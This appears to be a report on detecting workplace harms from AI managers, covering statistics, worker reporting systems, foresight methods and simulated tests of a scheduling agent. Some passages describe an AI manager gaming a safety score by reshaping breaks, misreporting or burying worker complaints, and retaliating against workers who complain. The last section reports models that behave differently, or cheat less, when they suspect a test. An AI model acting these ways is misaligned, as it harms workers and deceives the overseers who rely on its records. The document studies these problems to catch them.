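With this threshold, a team whose average stays at 20 would set off a false alarm about once every five years. If the average rose to 26, the alarm would take between five and six weeks on average to go off. A simpler rule, which sets off an alarm after any single week with a count of 33 or more, would keep false alarms nearly as rare but take almost ten weeks on average to detect the same rise. None of the six counts in the table would trigger the simpler rule.

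The calculation assumes that missed breaks are independent and that the team works the same number of shifts each week. A late delivery can make a whole crew miss its break at once, which makes false alarms more common. A larger crew will miss more breaks even if nothing else changes, so the expected count should scale with the number of shifts. The baseline has to come from a period when the work was reasonably safe. If the AI manager was already depriving people of breaks when measurement began, the chart will show those missed breaks as normal.

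Watching many charts also produces many false alarms. A company that tracks eight indicators at each of 100 sites has 800 charts. If each chart gives one false alarm every five years, the company would get about three a week, and safety staff might soon stop investigating them. Raising the threshold to 28 would reduce false alarms to roughly one every ten weeks, but a real rise would then take nearly ten weeks to detect.

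The company could also track fewer indicators. The Campbell Institute's *Challenge of Safety Metrics* (2025) found that organisations focusing on a few meaningful measures did better than those with an overwhelming amount of data. The company could also combine data from sites that received the same software update, as with injury counts.

### Hazards nobody chose to count

The main limit of this method is that someone has to choose the indicators. A safety officer who charts missed breaks already suspects that missed breaks are harmful. The charts can show a familiar hazard in a new place, or show that a problem somebody half expected has begun, but they can't show a harm that doesn't affect the chosen counts.

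Anomaly detection is meant to reduce this dependence on foresight. The software learns what an ordinary shift looks like from perhaps 40 logged quantities and scores each new shift by how far it departs from that pattern. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values and rates a shift as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate it from all the others.

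This can reveal combinations that no single chart would show. For example, a picker's speed, breaks and hours may all be normal even though the AI manager has started sending the picker to the bottom shelves for the last two hours of every shift. This pattern can show up even if nobody has thought of bending as a risk, as long as the logs include shelf height.

Most unusual shifts are harmless, however. A broken scanner or a public holiday can look stranger than a dangerous work pattern. Suppose a warehouse has 2,500 shifts a week and staff examine the strangest 1%, or 25 shifts. Suppose also that 20 of the 2,500 involve a new kind of harm, and that these are five times as likely as other shifts to be among the strangest. Staff would then find about one of the 20, and the other 24 shifts they examined would not involve the new harm.

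The method is weakest when an AI manager changes everyone's work at once. Software that keeps relearning from recent shifts will soon classify the new pattern as normal, because the recent data contain no other. The method also misses harms that were present from the first day, because they never look unusual in the data.

Comparing two versions of the AI manager is more promising. An employer that introduces an update at randomly chosen sites, perhaps to compare injury rates, can also train a model to predict from a shift's records which version was running. If the model does better than chance on shifts from sites that were not in its training data, the update has changed something about the work. Analysts can then identify which quantities helped the model predict the version, and set aside the changes that the developers intended. The remaining changes are side effects, which the employer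 can check before extending the update to every site.

The comparison may show that work has changed, but not whether the change harms workers. If the new version halves the time that colleagues spend near each other, only the workers can say whether they are lonelier or glad of the quiet. The comparison also can't detect anything the system doesn't record, which usually includes pain, fear and what happens after a worker goes home.

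### When the manager can influence the score

Hopkins warns that once an indicator has consequences, people have a reason to manage the indicator itself. Measures of activity are especially vulnerable, because people can improve them without lying. A manager who has to train more staff, for example, may in good conscience shorten the course. Records can also be false, as at Texas City, where staff ticked off start-up steps they had not completed.

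Counts of failures are harder to improve honestly, but people can still leave failures out, particularly when incentives depend on the count. Bayona and colleagues note this problem with injury figures. The Campbell Institute found that reporting structures that do not punish people help organisations keep using their indicators.

An AI manager may have even more control over its score, since it can both arrange the work and produce the records. If its developers add a penalty for each missed break, the system could reduce the penalty by giving people more time to rest. It could also schedule the break ten minutes into the shift, split a 15-minute break into three of five minutes, or count the time a picker spends waiting for a robot as a break. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because these alternatives improve the score as much as real rest does, and some of them reduce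 output less.

Leaving safety out of the score would be worse, because nothing in the score would then favor protecting breaks. The AI manager should be given the rules and the information it needs to follow them, such as how long a break must last and how hot the building is. A separate measure of the same harm should be withheld from it, such as door-sensor records of how long people spend in the break room, or their answers about fatigue.

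The withheld measure is most useful when it conflicts with the AI manager's own record. Suppose the logs show missed breaks falling from 20 a week to 8, while door sensors show average time in the break room falling from 27 minutes a shift to 21. The pickers are resting less even though the AI manager's number has improved. Human managers whose bonuses depend on that number should not control the withheld measure either. Safety staff or a joint committee with workers could hold it, and workers should know it exists, since secret monitoring would give them good reason to distrust the whole scheme.

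A withheld measure can become unreliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of the AI manager. If they adjust the manager every time the door sensors reveal a problem, and keep whichever version makes the problem disappear, they are selecting for good sensor results too. After enough rounds, they may end up with a version that keeps people in the break room while sending instructions to their headsets. The employer therefore needs to replace some of its withheld measures from time to time and use at least one of them only to check finished versions.

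## Reports from the workers being managed

Workers can describe a harm before it has a name. *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a worker in a Belgian car-industry warehouse said the software planned picking routes for speed and ignored weight, so people lifted heavier loads. Another worker said that a voice headset had left a sore spot on the head and that switching focus in smart glasses had made the worker "cross-eyed". Most of these problems would not have fitted on a form with tick boxes for slips, falls and strains.

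An open-ended report lets workers describe a problem before anyone has a category for it. Suppose a warehouse picker writes that the headset gave a new instruction while the picker was still on a ladder. One such report is only an anecdote, but if two more arrive from other shifts, whoever reads them can write a case definition ("instruction received while climbing"), search older reports for matches and ask other sites to look for it. Unlike a clinician's report, a worker's report doesn't require a diagnosis or even an injury.

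Workers can be wrong about what causes the harms they report. The Belgian worker felt the loads but could not see the routing code, so an investigator would have to compare routes with item weights before blaming the software.

### How aviation collects reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board, because the crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how these events led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

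Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send ASRS a voluntary report about anything that seemed unsafe. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), helps pay for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA doesn't employ the people who report or enforce the rules against them.

The FAA also offers limited immunity, under conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was accidental, involved no crime or accident and did not show a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within 10 days.

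Two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They combine reports of the same event, choose some for closer study and may phone the reporter with questions. Staff then return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroy the original. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter describes what people have reported.

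ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. Pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for it, and the FAA arranged a correction. Someone checking either chart alone might have found nothing wrong. A warehouse could have a similar problem if one program sets the pace of work and another schedules the breaks.

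ASRS has no power to order a correction. It is also not fully separate from employers. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected 126,000 ASRS reports in a year, with about 85% coming through airlines that forward reports from their own staff. An independent receiver can therefore work alongside an employer's scheme, as long as people can also report directly to the receiver.

NASA's smaller scheme for railways may be a closer model for warehouse workers than its scheme for pilots. Unlike pilots, who have reason to fear the regulator if they break a rule, warehouse pickers mainly fear their employer. Agreements between the rail regulator and participating companies can protect railway staff from action by their employer.

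Expert reading on this scale is affordable. NASA puts the contract cost at about $3 million a year for each scheme, or roughly $24 per ASRS report. At that price, if each of a company's 50,000 workers sent one report a year, the company would spend about $1.2 million a year.

### Why workers stay silent

A drop in reports can be as hard to interpret as a rise. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for US charter airlines, shows that monthly reports to its programme fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests several explanations, including the season, safer flying and lower participation.

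An employer whose near-miss reports drop after it installs an AI manager can't tell from the reports alone whether there were fewer near misses or workers reported fewer of them. It could ask a random sample of workers, in confidence, how many near misses they had seen and how many they had reported. Suppose 100 workers saw 50 and reported 10 in the month before the change, then saw 60 and reported 6 in the month after. Reports would have fallen by 40% even though workers saw 20% more near misses.

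Some workers stay silent because they fear discipline, especially when describing a near miss means admitting they broke a rule. Bonuses for injury-free periods also discourage reporting. If each member of a 20-person crew loses $100 when anyone reports an injury, one picker's report costs the other 19 people a total of $1,900. OSHA permits such bonuses in the United States if the employer takes steps to make sure workers still feel free to report.

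Productivity bonuses can discourage workers from asking for help with tasks that could injure them. At a UK warehouse in the study by Zanoni and colleagues, workers were allowed to ask each other for help with heavy items but avoided interrupting colleagues who were earning a bonus. The software would record the task as completed whether one person or two had lifted the item.

Workers in insecure jobs risk the most by reporting problems. The study covered nine warehouses in Belgium, Poland and the UK, and at one of them about 80% of the staff came from temporary agencies. A British union representative said that agency workers could lose work if someone pushed too hard on their behalf, because an agency can say it has none to offer. At one UK warehouse, only temporary workers had productivity targets, so the workers under the most pressure from the targets also had the strongest reasons not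 to complain about them.

### Safety representatives and symptom surveys

A safety representative can raise a complaint on behalf of a group, so that no individual worker has to be named. Workers at a Belgian warehouse tried out a handheld scanner that was due to replace voice instructions and complained that it strained their necks. The company halted its introduction. Zanoni and colleagues found that such involvement was rare.

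*Worker participation and representation* (Molina, Caprile and colleagues, 2024), a study for EU-OSHA, explains why workers' representatives often miss harm from AI managers. The software blends into ordinary work, so people may not notice that it is making decisions. Suppliers treat its workings as trade secrets, and few representatives are trained to interpret them. Employers can also refuse to negotiate where unions are weak, which is often the case in small firms and on delivery platforms.

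In one of the study's cases, a Danish manufacturer took a careful approach to introducing smartwatches for allocating tasks. It agreed a plan with workers' representatives, and a few volunteers wore the watches and reported any effects to management, the shop steward and the safety representatives. The company then extended the scheme slowly, and only to willing workers. However, volunteers may tolerate constant messages better than their colleagues, and workers at the company still knew little about what data the devices collected or how managers used that data.

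The study draws on 34 documents and a handful of cases, most of them from earlier research. It shows that representatives can influence these systems, but it does not show how many harms they find that others would miss. *Digital technologies for worker management* (Pesole and Cetrulo, 2024) compares two car-industry companies, one Italian and one Belgian. The Italian company involved workers in adopting the technology and the Belgian one did not, and workers reported less stress at the Italian company. The Italian company was also smaller and had almost no staff turnover, while the Belgian one relied heavily on temporary contracts. Any of these differences could have affected stress.

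Representatives can also look for harm that nobody has complained about. In body mapping, workers put stickers on an outline of a body to show where they hurt. If 12 of 15 pickers on one route mark the same hip, and only 3 of 15 on another route do, the group has found a pattern, even though each picker might have blamed the pain on age. Marking a shared poster is quick and requires little language skill. But workers who fear being seen as unfit may not mark it, so people should be able to fill in a copy privately.

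Symptom surveys can show how common a problem is, which voluntary reports can't, because they also count the workers who don't have it. The standard Nordic questionnaire, for example, asks about trouble in nine regions of the body over the past 12 months and the past seven days. If 60 of 300 pickers surveyed report hip pain, the rate is 20%, which the employer can compare with the rate at another site or in an earlier month.

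The questionnaire should also include an open question, such as "What about your work has started to bother you recently?" It's better not to mention a software update in the question, because doing so may lead people to blame the update for problems they already had.

### Requests for workers' own data

Workers who feel their job has become harder may be able to check this against their employer's records. Under EU data protection law, people can ask an employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the employer normally has a month to reply. In California, warehouse workers who believe a quota has kept them from taking breaks or forced them to violate safety rules can request a description of the quota and their own work-speed data for the past 90 days.

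One worker's file may show that their pace rose in March, but not whether the AI manager, the season or the worker's own habits caused the rise. If 30 workers pool their files and find that their pace all rose on the same day, a changed setting is a much more likely explanation. Workers at other sites can then check whether their pace rose on that date too.

Spain also gives workers' representatives a collective right to information about the software, even when the software does not make the final decision. According to the government guidance that Molina and colleagues describe, this information includes the variables and their weights, error rates, audits, and changes that affect how the algorithm operates. The company does not have to disclose the source code, but it must explain the system in terms that people without technical training can understand. The list of changes is probably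 the most useful part for someone tracing a new harm, because it shows when each change was made.

### How workarounds hide strain

The records that workers obtain this way can be misleading, partly because workers adapt to being measured. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports on two years of research among Amazon warehouse workers. Cheon followed three online communities and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. Workers described many "tricks" for raising their rates or gaining a few minutes of rest.

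| What the worker does | What the record shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ten identical books in a row, then shelves them together | Ten very fast tasks | How long shelving really takes |
| Prints the barcodes and scans them in one place | A high picking rate | That the route involves too much walking |
| Logs out for five minutes to get a new route | A better rate on the new route | That the first route was too spread out |
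| Asks a friend to scan an item at the worker's station | Continuous activity | A trip to the toilet or a short rest |
| Leaves the last item unscanned until after the break | A break of normal length | That the official break was too short |

An analyst who looked only for slow work or long gaps would find little wrong. Worse, if the AI manager learned its targets from these records, it could treat a pace that workers reached only with tricks as sustainable for everyone. New workers who didn't know the tricks would then have to move faster to meet the target.

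Human managers also change the logs. When the system logs a worker as inactive, a manager can accept the worker's explanation and clear the entry. This can correct unfair entries, such as one that recorded a woman as on break for an hour while she was working. But one worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers hid hours to improve their own productivity figures. Anyone using the logs to look for strain therefore needs the original entries as well as the corrected ones.

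The study's 16 interviews are too few to show how common each trick is. Most participants were in their twenties, and people who join online communities about their job may know more tricks than other workers. The difficulty of finding participants is also informative, since many workers suspected that the researcher worked for Amazon, cited confidentiality agreements or said they had no energy to talk.

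In the study of Amazon's robotic warehouses, workers learned how the tracking worked mainly from online communities, since the pace and layout of the warehouses left little time for conversation. Posts can reveal a problem early, as they helped to do there. However, the number of replies to a post reflects how much it interested people rather than how many workers were harmed, so a thread with 500 replies may concern a single injury.

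An investigator also has to be careful with what workers disclose. If a report says that pickers rest by asking friends to scan for them, the employer could stop this without changing the target, and the pickers would lose their only rest. The investigator should report that pickers need rest but keep how they get it confidential.

### Complaints about the AI manager

Workers who message a language-model agent that manages them will sometimes complain about the agent's decisions. For example, a picker might write, "My shoulder has hurt every night since the target went up." The agent could unintentionally lose this warning in several ways.

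The agent might move the picker to the packing station and close the case. The picker would benefit, but everyone else would still be working to the same target. It might soften the complaint by telling the owner that it had dealt with "one comfort concern", leaving out the pain, the date and the target. Or it might keep no lasting record, and so treat a second picker's complaint a month later as the first of its kind. If its developers scored it on how few complaints remained open, the first two responses would improve its score.

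Such a memory failure happened at Andon Market, where Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. According to The Next Web, it applied the policy only after people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory. The lapse worked in the employee's favour, but forgetting a complaint about exhaustion would not. The OECD entry on Luna's false statements is another reason not to rely on an agent's own summary of what staff have told it.

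Luna's employees have people to turn to. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Andon Labs' staff step in on personnel matters, such as how to pay workers for shifts that Luna cancels unexpectedly. Fortune also reports that the company has built in protections for workers. Staff can manage this in one shop, but a company with a thousand shops would need a formal way for workers to reach a person.

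An agent can also accidentally punish a worker for complaining. If it responds to the picker's report of a sore shoulder by offering fewer shifts, the picker loses pay and colleagues learn not to report pain. A human manager might do the same, but the agent could do it at every site on the same day.

An independent reporting route needs to bypass the AI manager completely. Workers should be able to write or speak to a person outside the chain of command, in their own language and during paid time. Agency staff and former workers should have access too. The person who receives a report should store the original words and the time of arrival where the AI manager can't read, edit or delete them. That person also needs the authority to obtain logs and have them preserved before the employer's system erases them.

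Confidentiality is harder to provide here than in aviation. An investigator needs the site and shift to match a complaint with the software's records, and those details may identify the worker. Whoever receives the complaint could request the logs for everyone on that shift and then find the relevant entries. They could also give the worker a code for adding to the report later, because a disorder that develops slowly may need months of follow-up. Neither measure would protect confidentiality much in a shop with two or three employees, where anyone could guess who had complained, so protection from retaliation matters more there.

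The recipient of the reports can check for retaliation because it knows who made them. For two months after each report, it could compare the worker's hours, tasks and scores with those of similar colleagues who had not reported. One worker's hours could drop for an innocent reason, but if workers who had reported lost hours as a group, the recipient should investigate.

Some workers will still complain to the AI manager because it is the quickest way to change a shift. The system should automatically copy those messages to the receiver before the AI manager processes them. The employer can test this by having staff send planted complaints. If staff send 20 and all arrive intact, the system could still be losing up to 14% of complaints, at 95% confidence, so a large company should send more than 20 and repeat the test after every update.

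Finally, workers need to hear what came of their reports. A short notice such as "three people reported getting instructions while on ladders, and the headset now holds instructions until the worker is down" shows that reporting is worth the effort. It may also prompt another worker to report a case the change did not fix.

### Sorting free text with language models

A large scheme may receive more reports than its staff can compare. A language model can convert each report into a list of numbers, so that reports with similar meanings have similar numbers. Software then groups the similar reports, and the model suggests a label for each group. People should read a sample from every group. They should also read every report that fits no group, since it may be the first sign of a new harm.

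In the public comments on NASA's 2025 filing, one person recommended using language models to summarise reports. Another warned that automated processing would harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. NASA said that it and the FAA were considering better processing techniques but gave no accuracy figures for them.

Machines are already good at sorting reports into known categories. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a neural network to code the written injury descriptions in its national survey, and in 2018 the bureau estimated that the network made 39% fewer errors than its human coders. Finding a category that nobody has defined is a different task, and a model can fail at it completely and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports describe a new harm. A model that files all 10 under "back pain" and makes 20 other mistakes is 97% accurate, even though it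 identified none of the reports the investigator was looking for.

A better test is to hide a known category from the model. Investigators could remove heat illness from its list, give it a year of old reports and see whether it still groups the heat cases together. If it scatters them among "tiredness", "headache" and "other", it would probably scatter cases of a new harm too. They should also test it on badly written reports and reports in several languages, because agency and migrant workers may write many of the reports that matter most.

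## Foresight exercises and simulated tests

Workers can report a new harm only after it starts to affect them. An employer can look for harms before an AI manager, or a new version of one, starts giving instructions to real people, by running a foresight exercise or a simulated test. A simulated test puts the software in an invented situation and records what it does.

### The main methods

Some foresight methods look years ahead at a whole industry, and others examine a single system in detail.

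| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Journals, trade press, blogs and interviews | A list of trends and early signs of change |
| Delphi panel | Experts' separate answers over two or more rounds | A ranking or estimate, and a record of where the experts still disagree |
| Scenarios | A few important uncertainties | Several accounts of the future, each with its own hazards |
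| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of the system's parts or steps | Ways each one can fail, ranked by score |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A design, and guide words such as "more" and "late" | Departures from the design, with their causes and safeguards |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The losses to avoid, and a map of who controls what | Unsafe instructions, how they could arise, and limits to prevent them |

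Members of a Delphi panel answer separately, read a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This makes it harder for the most senior person to decide the group's answer, though experts who read the same sources can still all make the same mistake.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team usually rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. The product can rank a minor fault above a dangerous one. Suppose a scheduling fault could leave an untrained person alone with dangerous machinery, and the team rates it 10, 2 and 3, for a score of 60. A fault that scrambles the order of names on the rota might get 3, 5 and 5, for a score of 75. FMEA also starts from parts that fail, so it can miss harms that occur when every part works as designed, such as an AI manager exhausting workers.

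In HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, a team applies a set of guide words to each element of a design. For a rota, "more" applied to consecutive shifts suggests a fortnight without rest, and "late" applied to notice suggests a change that arrives the night before. "Other than" applied to the worker suggests that a forklift shift could go to someone who can't drive a forklift.

STPA, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. It suits software that works exactly as its designers specified but still causes harm.

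### A scheduling agent worked through with STPA

In the first of the analysis's four steps, a team names the losses it wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is injury or illness from exhaustion, and the hazard is a worker going too long without a day off.

The team then draws the control structure. In it, the owner gives the agent a goal, and the agent approves, refuses or moves shifts through a scheduling tool. Workers send requests and turn up for work, and a human manager can reverse the agent's decisions. The drawing may already reveal a gap, such as no way for information about workers' tiredness to reach the agent.

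In the third step, the team checks four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe.

| How the agent's action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | It gives no rest day to someone who has worked six days in a row |
| The agent takes it | It approves an extra shift on a worker's only rest day that week |
| The agent takes it at the wrong time | It moves a rest day at ten o'clock the night before |
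| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps holiday overtime on the rota after the rush has ended |

The last step is to ask how each unsafe action could happen. In the second row, the agent may judge each request separately and never count the days. It may have lost the rota, as Luna did the day after Andon Market opened. It may treat the worker's own wish as enough reason. The worker may have a second job with a different scheduler, so neither program has the full count. Or the human manager may see only the requests that the agent refused.

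These causes need different remedies. Better memory would not help an agent that assumes every willing worker is rested. If the scheduling tool had a built-in limit, it could reject the shift regardless of what the agent decided and pass the request to a person. That would address most of the causes, but not the second job.

The wording of the limit also matters. If the rule requires one rest day in each calendar week, a worker who has Monday off in the first week and Sunday off in the second works 12 days in a row. In *Mendoza v. Nordstrom*, the California Supreme Court read the state's day-of-rest law as applying to each workweek, so such a schedule can be lawful. A team might accept it if they started from the law, but would limit consecutive workdays if they started from the risk of exhaustion.

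STPA depends heavily on its first step, listing the losses to prevent. If nobody lists loneliness, the team has no reason to look for instructions that cause it. The control structure also goes out of date whenever the agent gains a new power, such as messaging workers at home.

### EU-OSHA's predictions for 2025

In March 2016 EU-OSHA commissioned a study of how digital technology might affect safety and health at work by 2025. Now that 2025 has passed, the hazards named in *Foresight on new and emerging occupational safety and health risks* (Stacey, Ellwood and colleagues, 2018) can be compared with what happened.

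The team first identified 92 trends through horizon scanning and interviewed 19 experts by telephone. It then ran a "Delphi-like" survey. The first round drew 114 usable responses from 22 countries, but only 11 people answered the second. Answers in a Delphi survey are supposed to improve when panel members reconsider them, and here very few did. The team also worried that respondents would favour subjects then in the news, so it tried to keep weaker signals on the list.

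At a small workshop, the team and a few outside experts picked the trends that could matter most and separated those with a predictable outcome from those that could go several ways. Two axes based on the uncertain trends produced four scenarios.

| | Low growth and patchy use of technology | High growth and wide use of technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Supportive government and public** | Evolution | Transformation |
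| **Resistance and low trust** | Fragmentation | Exploitation |

In a second workshop, 26 independent experts and policymakers identified the hazards in each scenario. In a third, participants proposed policies for one scenario and checked whether they would also work in the other three, a technique known as wind tunnelling.

Stacey and colleagues stress that scenarios are not forecasts, so it would be unfair to mark "Fragmentation" wrong because Europe turned out differently. But they also listed 11 challenges they considered likely in all four scenarios, which are close to forecasts. The table below scores eight of these challenges and a firmer statement from the study's discussion of jobs.

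| What the study expected | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance pressure from algorithmic management | In a 2022 survey, 52% of workers said digital technology determined their speed | Hit |
| Longer working lives | The expected working life in the EU rose to about 37 years by 2024 | Hit |
| More stress from monitoring | Eurofound's 2024 data link monitoring in strained jobs to exhaustion, but can't show which came first | Partial hit |
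| Physical strain from online work outside offices | Regular home working more than doubled in 2020, mainly because of Covid-19, but that measures exposure, not strain | Partial hit |
| More workers treated as self-employed and outside safety rules | The EU adopted a directive against false self-employment on platforms in 2024, but trends in the numbers are uncertain | Partial hit |
| A "significant proportion" of new workers in jobs that did not yet exist | Most new workers still entered familiar occupations such as sales, care and warehouse work | Probable miss |
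| Automation that removes people from danger but brings new risks | Amazon's robotic sites had fewer severe injuries and more minor ones | Too vague, since almost any result would fit |
| Cyber-security risks from connected people and machines | Attacks became more common, but the study named no harm to workers that anyone could count | Too vague |
| Workers without the skills to cope with change | The study gave no level or measure | Too vague |

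The study's correct predictions are less impressive than they look. Amazon was already timing its pickers in 2018, and ride-hailing apps were already managing drivers, so anyone who expected these practices to spread would have got the first prediction right. HSE Review (2025) reported that the EU's online dashboard of safety data has since added charts on how digital technology affects autonomy and work pace. This suggests that the study chose the right subject, but the evidence is modest because EU-OSHA was involved in both the study and the dashboard.

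The list would have been little help to an investigator looking for a specific new harm. "Ergonomic risks" covers the uneven lifting in Danish warehouses, but the term is too broad to direct an investigator to it. None of the 11 challenges describes a manager that is too accommodating, as Luna was.

### How well people and models anticipate harm

Most of the experimental evidence on expert panels is old and concerns numerical estimates. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi panels with other groups. Delphi did better than combining separate individual judgements in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. In many of these experiments, students estimated facts from almanacs, so the results support the procedure but don't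 show that it helps experts think of hazards nobody has encountered.

Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A list of hazards that assumes an AI manager can't yet negotiate pay or run a disciplinary meeting may therefore go out of date quickly.

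Structured methods don't guarantee consistent results either. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two hospital teams analyse the same use of two antibiotics. Only about 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both lists. An employer that relies on one team is likely to miss problems that another team would find.

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 12 in common. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, then:

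estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different hazards, so about 42 would be on neither. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to imagine tends to be hard for the other too.

People without technical training can identify harms that experts leave out. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun and colleagues asked 295 members of the public to imagine uses of AI and what could go wrong with them. The participants raised harms, such as distrust of institutions, that complemented those on experts' lists. Pickers and drivers would also have the advantage of knowing which official procedures their colleagues ignore.

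Language models can also suggest possible harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that reads a developer's prompt, shows news of related AI incidents and generates possible uses, people affected and harms. In a study with 42 people building AI applications, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. Current models are far more capable than those of 2024 and can list several hundred possible harms for a scheduling agent. But neither study checked which of the imagined harms later occurred.

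An employer could run that check itself by giving a model the specification of an older system, asking for likely harms and comparing the answers with what had happened since. Suppose ten unexpected harms had emerged. If the model listed 200 possibilities, including eight of the ten, it found 80% of the harms, but 96% of its suggestions were false alarms. If a group of warehouse pickers listed 30 possibilities, including five of the ten, they found half of the harms, with 83% false alarms. The longer list is better if software can check each item in the logs, but the shorter one may be better if a safety officer has to visit a warehouse each time.

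The cases should come from unpublished records. Recent news in a model's training data may cover Luna's May rota, and the model could then identify the hazard from memory.

### Rerunning the request for a month without rest

A simulated test can check how the agent handles a hazard from one of these lists. The tester gives the agent the instructions, records and tools it would have at work, sends a request and notes the decision, without assigning the resulting shifts to real workers.

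After a person at Andon Labs reversed Luna's approval of a request for a month without a day off, the company reran the request 21 times using different models. The models refused in about two thirds of the runs, mostly out of concern about overwork and rarely because of the law.

Luna's own account of why it approved the original request is weaker evidence. According to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary on Andon Labs' research, the employee wanted to save for a car, and Luna later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." A model can produce a persuasive explanation of a decision even when the explanation is wrong about the cause. Rerunning the request without the sympathetic reason can test the explanation. If the agent then approves the request less often, eagerness to please becomes a more likely cause.

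Roughly seven of the 21 reruns also ended in approval, so the original approval was not a freak event. The reruns also show that the choice of model or chance variation between runs can change the answer. There were too few runs to give a reliable approval rate. With 14 refusals in 21 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 45% to 83%, even if all the runs came from a single model. Results for individual models are less certain still. A model that refused three times out of three could still approve more than half of such requests.

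Testers need many more runs to detect rare approvals. If an agent approves one such request in 100, a tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval. But at a company that receives 5,000 of these requests a year, the agent would approve about 50 of them.

Testers should try both a worker who persists and a rota that is lawful but exhausting, because an agent's reason for refusing one request may affect which others it accepts. If it refuses because of the risk of overwork, it may give in when the worker replies, "I feel fine, and I need the money." If it refuses only because of the law, it may accept the lawful run of 12 days.

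They should also send the request in pieces. In May, the employee asked for the whole month at once, which made the problem easy to see. Someone who asks for one extra shift every few days could get the same rota without sending an alarming message. This version tests whether the agent keeps track of the total, and it needs a long simulation with an ordinary amount of clutter. The Next Web reports that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model was only part of the system. A rerun with the same model and a complete, tidy rota would not reproduce the memory failures that affected the shop.

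A general score for how an agent treats workers can miss this harm. In Andon Labs' tests of conflicts between staff and business, the model GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time, according to LobsterBlog. The employee in May wanted the shifts, so siding with the employee would have meant approving them. Someone who chose GLM 5.2 to protect workers because of its score might therefore not have prevented the harm.

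### Models that suspect a test

Test results are harder to apply to real work if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and such suspicion is now common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A request for 31 consecutive shifts from an invented employee of an invented shop could easily arouse the same suspicion.

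A model's suspicion that it is being tested does little damage unless it affects the model's decisions. Anthropic found internal signs of such an effect in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), cites these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how far the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

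In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the figures come from one task. An employer that compared the two versions only in a labelled test would see cheating drop from 53% to 7%, whereas without the label it dropped from 57% to 34%.

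Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

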